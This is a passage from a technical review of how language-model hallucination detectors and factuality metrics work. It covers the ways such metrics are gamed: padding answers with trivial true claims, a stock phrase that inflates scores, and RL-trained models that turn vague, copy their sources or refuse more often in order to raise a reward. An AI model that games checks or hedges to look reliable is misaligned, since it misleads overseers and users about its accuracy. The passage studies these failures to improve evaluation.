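| Wiki-FACTOR | Correctness | 0.039 | <0.001 | 0.231 | 0.001 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | Consistency | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.003 | 0.058 |
| Med-HALT | Correctness | <0.001 | 0.404 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
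| Med-HALT | Consistency | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.008 | <0.001 |

The paper's conclusion that the techniques detect consistency, not correctness, holds for TruthfulQA but is too strong for the other two benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, none of the four scores separated correct from incorrect answers at the 0.05 level. Across all three benchmarks, the scores separated consistent from inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 cases, and correct from incorrect answers in six. The p-values don't measure the size of these differences, so a score could differ reliably between correct and incorrect answers and still be useless in practice.

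None of the four scores compares sampled answers. SelfCheck is named after SelfCheckGPT, but it is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether its chosen answer is correct. SelfCheck shows the reverse of the general pattern on Wiki-FACTOR. The experiment therefore supports the broader point that a model's certainty doesn't always match its accuracy, but it doesn't test entailment-based detectors. Multiple-choice questions also prevent a model from hedging in its own words.

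### Refusals as a cluster

TruthfulQA's answer choices include some noncommittal ones. Ganesh and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct tended to answer inconsistently on questions that needed clarification or had an unusual correct answer such as "I have no comment". When a model answers in free text, a detector's score for such replies depends mostly on whether the model words them the same way each time.

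Farquhar and colleagues needed their special rule for refusals only with GPT-4, because the six models in their main experiments seldom refused. In the biography test, each question had three new answers plus the original claim. If all three new answers were the same refusal, they would form one cluster and the original claim another, so the score would already be 0.56 without the rule. The rule raises it to the maximum, 1.39.

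Without the rule, refusing only some of the time also lowers the score. A model that gives ten different dates for a birthday gets 2.30. If it gives the same refusal seven times and three different dates otherwise, it gets 0.94, although it has no more information about the birthday. Varied wording raises the score when the classifier puts refusals in separate clusters, as it did with wordy refusals in the clustering audit of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

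Liu left refusals in the TruthfulQA answers, reasoning that the models tested produced few. Liu expects refusals to be a bigger problem for commercial models, whose safety filters can return the same refusal every time and so raise the single-cluster rate.

Some training methods produce uniform refusals on purpose. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024), Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues sampled ten answers to each training question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They replaced the target answer with "I don't know the answer" if the semantic entropy of the ten answers was above a chosen threshold, and kept the model's own answer if it was below. They then fine-tuned the model on these targets.

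If the training works perfectly, the questions with the highest semantic entropy beforehand will have a semantic entropy of zero afterwards, because all ten samples will be the same refusal. This is harmless if the user can see the refusal, but it would mislead an automated system that treats a low score as a sign that the model has the answer.

Semantic entropy would give a model that refuses every question a perfect score on each one. Tjandra and colleagues avoid this problem in their own evaluation by counting refusals separately. Their measure runs from 0 for a model that answers every question correctly to 1 for one that answers every question wrongly, and a model that refuses every question gets 0.71.

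## Experiments that game the score or use it as a reward

Semantic entropy has a loophole for uniform refusals, and other scores have similar loopholes. Researchers have found them by editing text until its score rises, and by training a model on a score and watching how its answers change. Most of these experiments check an answer against a document rather than other samples. They are still relevant to generic answers, because both documents and other samples support a vague claim more easily than a precise one.

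### Padding an answer with obvious facts

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that a reference source supports. Metrics such as FActScore calculate it by using a language model to split the answer into short claims, then checking each claim against Wikipedia. A biography that only repeats "Biden is a human" therefore has a precision of 100%.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, measured how much such text can raise the score. They wrote biographies of five people in two styles. The uninformative ones made statements true of almost anyone, such as "Song Kang has a name", and the repetitive ones reworded one easy fact, such as the person's nationality, up to about twenty times. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct write more biographies in each style, then fine-tuned Mistral and GPT-2, a much weaker model, on the results. They scored the new biographies with FActScore, then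 again after adding CORE, their remedy.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without CORE, GPT-2's empty biographies scored 28 percentage points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. Repetition did not work for GPT-2, probably because that tactic requires at least one true fact about the person.

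The attack gains less when ordinary answers already score well. On medical questions, where a different metric checked the claims by web search, Mistral's ordinary answers scored 83.4% and its uninformative ones 83.6%.

Padding can also hide errors. If a biography makes 20 claims and half are false, adding ten obviously true claims raises its precision from 50% to 67%. Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in real biographies, then appended sentences from the fine-tuned models. With fewer than ten added sentences, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals.

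They did not try this on detectors that compare samples. "Song Kang has a name" would probably get a low suspicion score from SelfCheckGPT, since nothing in the samples would contradict it. If a detector averaged its sentence scores, such padding would lower the suspicion score of a false answer. It would not lower the score from the version in OpenHalDet, which uses the highest sentence score.

### How CORE filters the claims

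CORE works between the splitting and checking steps, and selects which claims to check:

1. The user lists statements that are true of nearly every subject. For biographies, the list has nine templates, including "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X is famous".
2. A classifier trained on UNLI's graded ratings estimates each claim's probability given each of these statements. The claim's weight is −ln p, where p is the highest of the estimates. A claim with a p of 0.95 has a weight of 0.05, and one with a p of 0.02 has a weight of 3.91.
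3. An ordinary NLI classifier identifies claims that the listed statements entail, and CORE drops them.
4. CORE selects the claims with the highest total weight, with the restriction that no selected claim may entail another.

The metric then calculates precision from only the selected claims. The filter also handles some answers that cover every possibility. If an answer claims that a coin landed both heads and tails, checking the two halves separately gives a precision of 50%. CORE instead selects the combined claim, which is false, so the precision is 0.

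The filter is much better at removing trivial claims than generic ones. "Mark Bils was born in the twentieth century" does not follow from "Mark Bils is a person", so the filter would probably keep it with a modest weight. The filter would need a separate template to remove an answer such as "it depends on several factors". In the experiments, Mistral's uninformative text still scored 36% on biographies and 54% on geography. Some of that text may have contained real information, or the classifiers may have missed empty claims. CORE also lowered the score of ordinary medical answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, and without human labels it is unclear whether the lower figure is more accurate.

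### A stock phrase that raises scores

Padding raises factual precision because the added claims are true, but text that makes no claim can also raise scores on some metrics. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics that score a summary against its source document. They looked for word pairs characteristic of the top-scoring fifth of summaries for each metric, and found pairs such as "the document" and "document discusses". They then tried replacing the summary with the fragment "the document discusses" and adding the fragment to the summary.

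The fragment alone scored more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries on four metrics. One of these, SummaC-Conv, is built on an NLI classifier, and the other three are models trained for this kind of scoring. Adding the fragment to a summary raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's factual errors did, but SummaC-Conv's scores did not rise after such corrections. In one hand-picked example, adding the fragment raised the score of a claim that water has "structural memory" from 0.005 to 0.49.

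The fragment neither follows from the document nor conflicts with it, so its high scores must come from its wording. A generic answer might also be scored as entailed partly because of its wording. But the researchers chose the fragment because it was common in high-scoring summaries, and short answers to factual questions rarely mention a document. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence of how often a classifier would wrongly merge two sampled answers.

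GPT-4o-mini, prompted to rate consistency, barely responded to the phrase, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When the source contradicted that knowledge, it rated an unsupported but true summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, versus 0.2% of comparable cases with accurate sources.

### Training summarisers on an entailment reward

A model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to exploit a weak score without anyone designing an attack. The model writes several outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used this method on models that write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The reward was the log of an NLI classifier's probability that the article entailed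 the summary. A KL penalty lowered the reward when the model's word probabilities moved away from the original model's.

The table compares the original 11-billion-parameter model with two trained versions, which also used different sampling temperatures. The last three rows are based on people's yes-or-no answers about summaries of 100 articles.

| Measure | Original | Strong KL penalty | Weak KL penalty |
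|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed by the article, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Mean length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Summary words that also appear in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Fully supported by the article | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Salient | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |

Training with the weak penalty made the summaries 18% shorter and increased their use of the article's vocabulary. The length of copied passages grew only slightly, so the model was not simply quoting more. The raters were much stricter than the classifier both before and after training, but both found similar improvements, about 29 and 31 percentage points.

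Some of the improvement came from summaries giving less detail. Roit and colleagues compared summaries of the same articles from different points in training with the strong penalty. They examined 60 cases where the classifier's verdict changed, usually from not entailed to entailed. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with a broader description. For example, an earlier summary said two astronauts had "landed in Florida", while a later one said they had "returned to Earth".

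The text became measurably less specific under an entailment reward, but this wasn't necessarily harmful. Raters were not asked about informativeness, but their ratings improved on the closest question, which was about salience. Since people judged only 27.3% of the original summaries to be fully supported, many of the lost details may have been false.

The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, did worse in an experiment comparing model sizes, where its summaries shrank to about half the length of the reference summaries. In another run with a model of that size, summaries shrank only from 20.5 to 17.7 words, so the severe shortening probably depended on the training settings as well as the size.

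### Training on the share of supported claims

Longer answers give a model more ways to raise its score without becoming more useful. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on open-ended factual questions. They scored answers with VeriScore, which extracts checkable claims and looks for support in web search results. They compared several rewards on six sets of questions. The win rate in the table is the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the original model's.

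| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and overall quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone can make answers less detailed, but in this test the number of supported claims rose. This may be because their formula divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one, which discourages very short answers. An answer with a single supported claim scores 0.5, while an answer with 30 claims, all supported, scores 0.97. The average number of supported claims did fall, from 23.5 to 17.5, in a preparatory stage when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the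 most precise of ten answers to each question.

Rewarding a model for the number of supported claims increased that number, but its win rate fell to 36.9%. On closer reading, Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes called him an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

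The study did not count general statements, and an answer can lose a comparison for other reasons. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured empty sentences directly. They had models answer questions using retrieved passages and rewarded them for the share of sentences that a checker judged the passages to support. They called a sentence vacuous if the checker also accepted it with only the question as evidence. For example, "The song was released" is vacuous as an answer to a question about a song.

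Results for Qwen3.5-9B on one question set show how the model's behaviour depended on the penalties added to the reward.

| Training | Supported sentences | Words per answer | Words copied from passages | Vacuous sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 73.5 | 38.8% | 21.5% | 6.1% |
| Reward alone | 98.9% | 13.7 | 72.8% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| Reward with KL penalty | 92.3% | 60.0 | 39.2% | 28.5% | 14.7% |
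| Reward with copying penalty | 92.0% | 36.9 | 11.8% | 67.4% | 64.5% |

With the reward alone, answers became very short and mostly copied, but the share of vacuous sentences fell slightly. Copying was an easier way to get a high score than being vague. The KL penalty kept copying near its original level, and both vacuous sentences and refusals increased. They increased much more with the penalty for copying.

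Averaged over five question sets, training with the KL penalty raised the vacuous share from 26.3% to 53.8% for Qwen3.5-4B, while refusals rose from 5.3% to 43.9%. Refusals may account for much of the increase in the vacuous share, since the two rates rose together. For the two Llama models tested, the vacuous share rose by 1.3 percentage points or less.

Pham and colleagues also tried a reward that gives no credit to vacuous or copied sentences. With Qwen3.5-9B, it reduced the average share of vacuous sentences from 27.9% to 13.3%. When they removed only the test for vacuous sentences, the share was 19.1%, which suggests that the test contributed to the reduction. On this evidence, rewarding supported sentences can increase vagueness, but only for some models and penalties.

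### Rewarding agreement between samples

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turned semantic entropy into a training reward. Its method, EMPO, samples a group of answers to each question, clusters the ones with the same meaning, and rewards each answer by its cluster's share of the group. Unlike the rewards described so far, which compare an answer with a document, this one needs neither a source document nor a known correct answer.

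The table gives the rewards for eight answers to the question about Mark Bils's birthday, assuming that the generic answers all form one cluster.

| Eight sampled answers | Reward for each generic answer | Reward for each date | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six generic, two different dates | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.74 |
| Two generic, six different dates | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.91 |
| Two generic, six giving the same date | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
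| Eight generic | 1 | | 0 |

EMPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In the first row, each generic answer gets +0.58 and each date gets −1.73. Training would make the generic answers more likely even if one of the dates were correct.

In the second row, the generic answers are a minority but still earn twice as much reward as any date, because the dates are all different. This is the pattern to expect when a model has no information about the birthday. If it has that information, its answers should look more like the third row, where the date earns more.

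Zhang and colleagues recognise that a model could exploit the reward by becoming overconfident in its most common answer. To reduce this risk, they train only on questions whose semantic entropy lies between two thresholds. The upper threshold removes questions on which the model seems too uncertain to be reliable, and the lower one removes questions on which its answers already mostly have the same meaning.

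An upper threshold of 1.5, for example, would exclude the second row of the table but keep the first. A lower threshold above 0 would exclude the last row, but this would change nothing because eight equal rewards don't favor any answer over another. The thresholds depend only on cluster sizes, so they cannot distinguish six generic answers from six repetitions of the correct date.

EMPO's experiments left little room for vague answers. Some training questions were mathematical, and the rest came from a broad set of reasoning problems, from which the researchers removed proofs and any question with a reference answer longer than 128 characters. The model had to put its final answer in a marked box, and for the broader questions the clustering compared only the contents of the boxes. The final tests used maths problems and multiple-choice questions, where a vague answer would be wrong.

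Accuracy improved on those tests. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Five worked examples raised the untrained model's score to 46.8%, so much of the gain may have come from learning the answer format. Rewarding agreement can help on questions with specific answers, but these results don't show what it would do to answers about people or history.

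An early version of EMPO used DeBERTa to cluster answers to the broader questions, as semantic entropy often does. Zhang and colleagues report "frequent reward hacking", which they attribute to poor clustering, and they switched to a small language model trained to compare answers. They do not describe how the reward was hacked, so their report is not evidence that answers drifted towards vagueness.

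Other researchers have rewarded agreement with the majority answer, mostly on reasoning problems. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), prolonged training caused accuracy to collapse while the reward rose sharply. The model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. Like a generic answer, this one ignores the question, but it can be specific and false.

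Such failures are common, but they vary with the model and the reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that majority voting succeeded only with models specialised in maths. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), majority voting degraded more slowly than most of the other label-free rewards tested. One of those other rewards led to overly brief answers.

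Encouraging a model to try more varied answers may not help if the largest cluster is generic. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that when exploration treats all answers alike, it preserves the order of their probabilities. Such exploration can keep a correct minority answer among the samples, but it cannot make that answer more likely than a wrong majority answer.

The formula therefore predicts that a model rewarded for agreement will drift towards generic answers, but these experiments did not test that prediction. The drift is most likely on questions where the model's specific guesses disagree. It could improve those answers, since "in the twentieth century" is true and most of the guessed dates are false. It would be harmful if the model also became vague about facts it could state correctly. A test would need to measure specificity separately on questions the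 model could and could not answer before training.

Whether training would encourage hedged guesses depends on the reward. Suppose a model gives eight different dates, each hedged with "may", and the classifier labels them neutral to one another. Under EMPO's reward, each date forms its own cluster and receives 0.125, so none has an advantage. A reward for avoiding contradiction would give all eight close to the maximum, and training on it could teach a model to keep guessing but hedge its guesses.

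## Tests of repairs to the comparison between answers

EMPO's developers blamed poor clustering for the reward hacking they saw and replaced DeBERTa with a language model trained to compare answers. Researchers have tried similar changes in detectors, some using a language model as the judge and others measuring degrees of similarity instead of forming clusters. For long texts, the semantic entropy method turns each claim into a question, generates new answers to that question, and compares them. All these methods still treat agreement between samples as a sign that an answer is right.

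### Language models as judges

Sampled answers often make sense only alongside their question. "Paris" is not a claim by itself, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." Farquhar and colleagues therefore included the question when they used GPT-3.5 or DeBERTa to compare two answers. They asked GPT-3.5, "Does Possible Answer 1 semantically entail Possible Answer 2?" and required it to reply with one of the three NLI labels. GPT-3.5 worked well on sentence-length answers, but DeBERTa gave better results on biographies, where the answers were short.

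A language-model judge was not clearly more accurate in a direct comparison, although *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of the field, calls it "more flexible". McCabe and colleagues regrouped their human-sorted answers, 100 for each of the 131 short questions, in three ways: with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, with a DeBERTa classifier that did not receive the question, and with embeddings. The table shows how often each method matched the human annotator's decision on whether two answers belonged together.

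| Method | Questions with several meanings | Questions with one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, with the question | 84% | 80% |
| DeBERTa, without the question | 85% | 89% |
| Embeddings, strictest threshold | 82% | 77% |
| Embeddings, loosest threshold | 66% | 76% |

On questions with several meanings, the language model scored 0.72 on normalised mutual information and DeBERTa scored 0.64, where 1 means that two groupings are identical. McCabe and colleagues considered the two roughly equal and used DeBERTa because it was cheaper.

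The last column is more relevant to generic answers. When all the answers mean the same thing, every disagreement with the annotator is a missed paraphrase, and the language model missed 20% of pairs while DeBERTa missed 11%. The embedding figures in that column need some caution because a looser threshold should merge more pairs, but agreement fell from 80% to 76% between the two loosest settings, perhaps because of how the comparison counted outliers.

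GPT-4o-mini is much weaker than current models, so a newer judge might do better. The questions also asked for a word or a short phrase, which left little room for hedging.

People also disagree about these labels. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) cites tests by Farquhar and colleagues in which DeBERTa agreed with human raters 80% of the time and the raters agreed with one another 87% of the time. On those answers, a better judge could gain only about seven percentage points before it matched the raters' agreement with one another.

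Disagreements about grouping can also change a detector's final score. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) used two Qwen2.5 models to judge lists of five answers from models that interpret images, and gave each list a confidence score based on its groups. The score matched the human consensus on 66% of 100 lists and was within one point of it on 91%.

Merging answers by meaning can make a detector worse. For very short answers, *Anchor and Check* (2026) compared merging with a small NLI classifier to merging only answers with the same text. The classifier lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 0.011 to 0.026. An audit of 200 merged pairs found that 8% were clearly wrong, but the study didn't test whether those merges caused the drop. It used only one classifier, so a stronger judge might not have the same problem.

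Some researchers ask the judge a looser question, such as whether two responses "give the same answer to the question", the wording used in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026). In that paper, several fine-tuned versions of a model judge each pair, and the method merges the answers if the lowest of their probabilities for "yes" is at least one half.

This wording might merge "1998" with "October 1, 1998", which strict two-way entailment treats as different, and might merge a firm date with a hedged version of it. Both merges would be sensible for most purposes, but a lenient judge could also merge an exact date with "in the twentieth century". The study reports how often a group contains both a correct and an incorrect answer, which can reveal wrong merges but not unnecessary splits.

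Even a perfect judge would not help a contradiction-based check with hedged guesses, because neutral is the correct label for different dates with "may".

### Kernel language entropy and partial agreement

Nikitin and colleagues give an example in which strict clustering separates answers that differ only in detail. Llama 2 70B Chat repeatedly and correctly named James Hutton as the geologist who introduced the principle of uniformitarianism. Some answers added his nationality or explained the principle. The clustering step in semantic entropy treated only two of the answers as equivalent, and the resulting score indicated high uncertainty.

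Kernel language entropy, which gives partial credit for neutral labels, was designed for answers that agree but differ in precision. Suppose a model gives "March 22, 1958", "1958" and "the twentieth century" as answers to the question about Mark Bils. The date entails the year, and both entail the century, but none of the reverse entailments holds, so strict clustering produces three clusters.

In the kernel method, each of these pairs gets 1 for the entailment label and 0.5 for the neutral one, so every link has a weight of 1.5. For three answers joined by links of equal weight w, the default settings give eigenvalues proportional to 1, exp(−0.9w) and exp(−0.9w). With w = 1.5, these are 1, 0.26 and 0.26. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17, which have an entropy of 0.88.

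| Three answers | Clusters | Discrete semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three wordings of one date | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| A date, its year and its century | 3 | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| Three different dates, each with "may" | 3 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Three different dates, stated firmly | 3 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The last three rows have the same cluster count but different graded scores. Kernel scores are comparable only between samples of the same size, because three equivalent answers score 0.73 and ten score 0.15.

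When only some of the answers are generic, partial credit makes the model look more consistent, even if its specific guesses all conflict. In the earlier example, six answers say "in the twentieth century" and four give different dates. Each generic answer is compatible with all four dates, so it links them even though they contradict one another. The kernel score is about 0.7, but it rises to about 1.6 if six copies of a fifth date replace the generic answers. Strict clustering gives 1.23 in both cases.

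The weight of 1.5 also discards the direction of the entailment, which indicates which answer is broader. *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* (2024) keeps the direction and adds a claim-based step intended to make vague responses clearer. Direction could help identify the generic answers in a mixed sample, but not when every answer is equally generic, because none of the entailments are then one-way.

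### When graded scores work better

Nikitin and colleagues tested 12 models on five question sets. With its default settings, kernel language entropy had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 68% of the 60 combinations. McCabe and colleagues found that kernel language entropy ranked among the top three of 11 methods, while semantic entropy ranked seventh or lower.

Other studies are less favourable to the kernel method. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* that the same version did worse than discrete semantic entropy on Llama-3.1-8B. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) tested it on Falcon-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B with the same five question sets that Nikitin and colleagues used. It beat semantic entropy in only two of the ten combinations of model and question set.

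Answer length may explain the difference. The prompts in the two favourable studies asked for a complete sentence. Raveendran and colleagues asked for answers "as briefly as possible", and the Llama answers in the study by Nguyen and colleagues averaged 4.1 words. Answers that contain little beyond a name or date leave less for a graded score to measure. Nikitin and colleagues expect their method's advantage to grow as answers become longer and more nuanced. Hedged answers tend to be longer, so graded scores might work better on them, but none of these studies reports results for hedged answers separately.

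Nguyen and colleagues show that longer answers tend to form more clusters. On one question set, the rank correlation between the average length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and the number of clusters was 0.83. Once every answer has its own cluster, discrete semantic entropy is the same for every question, so it can't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Their alternative, semantic nearest neighbor entropy (SNNE), uses no clusters. For n answers, the score is

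SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ)

where f measures the similarity of two answers and τ controls how much weight the closest matches get. McCabe and colleagues describe word overlap as the best-performing choice for f. That choice could be a problem for hedged answers, because "It may have been March 22" and "It may have been May 19" share most of their words. The common hedge would make two different guesses look more alike.

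### Embeddings in place of entailment

Embeddings can also measure partial agreement. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of answers, which is close to 1 when their embeddings point in nearly the same direction. The uncertainty score is 1 minus the average similarity.

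In one example of what they call a generality mismatch, two answers say that mitochondria supply energy to cells, but only one adds "in the body". DeBERTa did not detect entailment in both directions, although the answers' cosine similarity was 0.974. Treating those answers as equivalent is reasonable.

The greater tolerance also lets more errors through. Grewal and colleagues compared the methods on real search questions, setting each method's threshold at the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

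| Model | Right answers accepted, embeddings | Right answers accepted, semantic entropy | Wrong answers accepted, embeddings | Wrong answers accepted, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 65% | 26% | 17% |
| Phi 3.5 | 76% | 67% | 22% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 56% | 33% | 23% |

The embedding method had the higher AUROC, but a user who mainly wants to avoid false answers might prefer semantic entropy at these thresholds. Cosine similarity also doesn't test for contradiction. Two sentences that differ only in a date may have very similar embeddings. This could be one reason Liu's embedding method so often put all ten answers in one cluster.

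Raveendran and colleagues keep the semantic entropy formula but form the clusters from embeddings. They attach the question to each answer, then group the answers with K-medoids, which builds each cluster around a representative answer from the sample. They choose the number of clusters based on how compact and well separated the clusters are.

Their method had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and question set. The margins were often small. With Falcon on trivia questions, for example, it scored 0.796 against 0.791 for semantic entropy. They also tuned two settings for each combination by choosing the values that gave the highest AUROC on labelled answers. Standard semantic entropy doesn't have those settings, so some of the advantage may come from the tuning.

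The algorithm puts all ten answers in one cluster only if their embeddings are practically identical. Otherwise it splits them into at least two clusters, so ten generic answers with different wording would score above 0. Ten correct dates with different wording would also score above 0, so the higher score reflects wording and not a lack of information. A generic answer repeated word for word would still score 0.

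### Turning claims into questions

Comparing whole passages causes a different problem, because one sample may describe a person's family and another their career. Most pairs of sentences are then neutral even if the model is consistent about every fact. Farquhar and colleagues deal with this by asking new questions about each claim in the original text:

1. A language model splits the passage into separate factual claims.
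2. For each claim, it writes six questions to which the claim could be an answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The detector calculates the semantic entropy of the three new answers and the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

The researchers tested the procedure on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of which the researchers judged false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than simply asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, with or without first showing it the new answers.

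The comparison used only 45 false claims and 105 true ones, so an AUROC of 0.8 would have a margin of error of about 0.08 either way, even if every claim were independent. Farquhar and colleagues say that writing the questions was the main source of errors, because some questions missed obvious aspects of a claim.

The procedure could help with hedged claims. A question such as "When was Mark Bils born?" calls for a date whether or not the original claim included "may", and the instruction to answer briefly discourages new hedges. If the model then gives three different dates, the detector can compare them directly. The biography experiment didn't separate hedged claims from firm ones, so it doesn't show how well the procedure works on hedged claims.

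A vague claim is harder because it could produce questions at different levels of detail. "Mark Bils was born in the twentieth century" might lead to either of these:

| Question | Three new answers | Semantic entropy with the original claim |
|---|---|---|
| In which century was Mark Bils born? | The twentieth century, each time | 0 |
| When was Mark Bils born? | Three different dates in 1958 | 0 or 1.04 |

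The second question has two possible scores because the biography test used the relaxed clustering rule, whose result depends on the order of the answers. The score is 0 if the original claim comes first and 1.04 if a date comes first.

Only the question about the date can reveal that the model lacks the exact birthday. But the original claim is true, so an experiment that labels claims true or false would count a high score as a false alarm. The choice of question therefore determines whether the detector tests the vague claim or the missing detail.

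Something similar could happen with "His success depended on several factors." If the new question is "What did his success depend on?", the model might answer "talent", "luck" and "hard work" in different samples. The variation would suggest that the original sentence had no particular factors behind it. Farquhar and colleagues asked for answers such as "a name, place, or thing", which should encourage specific answers like these, but they didn't report results for vague claims.

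The procedure also requires a lot of sampling. Six questions with three answers each make 18 new answers per claim, or about 129 for an average biography in the experiment. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) tests versions that ask five questions per claim and work with other uncertainty scores.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) recommends a simpler default that checks whether sampled responses entail each claim. Five responses are usually enough. This saves computation but provides no way to ask for missing detail. It also favours vague claims, since many different responses can entail the same broad statement.

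The study also uses these scores to remove low-confidence claims from the final answer. This improved accuracy, but it could delete the specific claims and keep the broad ones.

### Agreement on the same generic answer

None of these repairs helps when every sample has the same generic content. Ten wordings of "in the twentieth century" entail one another just as ten wordings of an exact date do, so a detector with a better comparison still finds that they agree.

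Kernel language entropy, SNNE and both embedding methods use graded similarity, but they still give ten identical answers the lowest possible score for a sample of that size, regardless of their content.

A more accurate judge could make generic answers harder to detect. Suppose a judge misses some paraphrases and splits ten versions of "it depends on several factors" into clusters of four, three, two and one. Their semantic entropy is 1.28, which might be high enough to be flagged. A perfect judge would put all ten in one cluster, lowering the score to 0. The earlier audit of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found mistakes of this kind in noncommittal replies.

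Turning claims into questions can avoid the problem only if it produces different samples. The new question must require more detail than the original claim gives, and the model must generate specific answers that vary. If every answer is "several factors", the new samples agree as completely as the old ones.

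## Tests of separate measures of commitment and information

Other researchers have added a second measurement to the comparison between samples, so agreement alone no longer counts in an answer's favour. Most measure how firmly an answer is worded or how specific it is, though one uses the raw scores the model computes for each token.

### Scoring the wording against the samples

In their work on hedging, Yona and colleagues give each answer two scores from 0 to 1. The first is decisiveness, which a language model (Gemini Ultra in their experiments) judges from the wording alone. Its instructions give example scores, such as 0.8 for an answer that begins "I think" and 0.5 for a claim offered as one of two possibilities.

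The second score is confidence, the share of 20 further samples that don't contradict the claim. For an answer with one claim, the two scores combine into a measure of faithfulness:

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

When the researchers added hedges to 100 answers, the automatic decisiveness scores generally agreed with the probabilities that survey respondents had assigned to the same phrases. On another 100 examples, the automatic confidence scores had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

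Suppose a model has no information about Mark Bils's exact birthday, and its 20 further samples all name other dates in 1958. The table shows scores for three possible main answers, assuming that the judge gives "may" a decisiveness of 0.4.

| Main answer | Decisiveness | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was March 22, 1958 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It may have been March 22, 1958 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
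| He was born in the twentieth century | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The confidence score exposes the hedged guess. Because the judge compares bare claims, the score is 0 with or without "may".

The generic answer gets the highest score on both measures because its wording is firm and none of the dates contradicts it. Its high faithfulness score is justified, since the model's samples do support the century. But a detector that required both firm wording and agreement would still pass this answer, which leaves the question almost entirely unanswered. Yona and colleagues count contradictions instead of requiring two-way entailment so that "Hawaii" does not count against "Honolulu, Hawaii", but this also means that a century does not count against a specific date within it.

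An answer that avoids the question has no claim to score, so the judge needs a default, and researchers have chosen opposite ones. Yona and colleagues set decisiveness to 1.0 for such answers and never count a stock reply as a contradiction. Together, these rules would give perfect faithfulness to a model that refused every time, but Yona and colleagues exclude refusals from their results.

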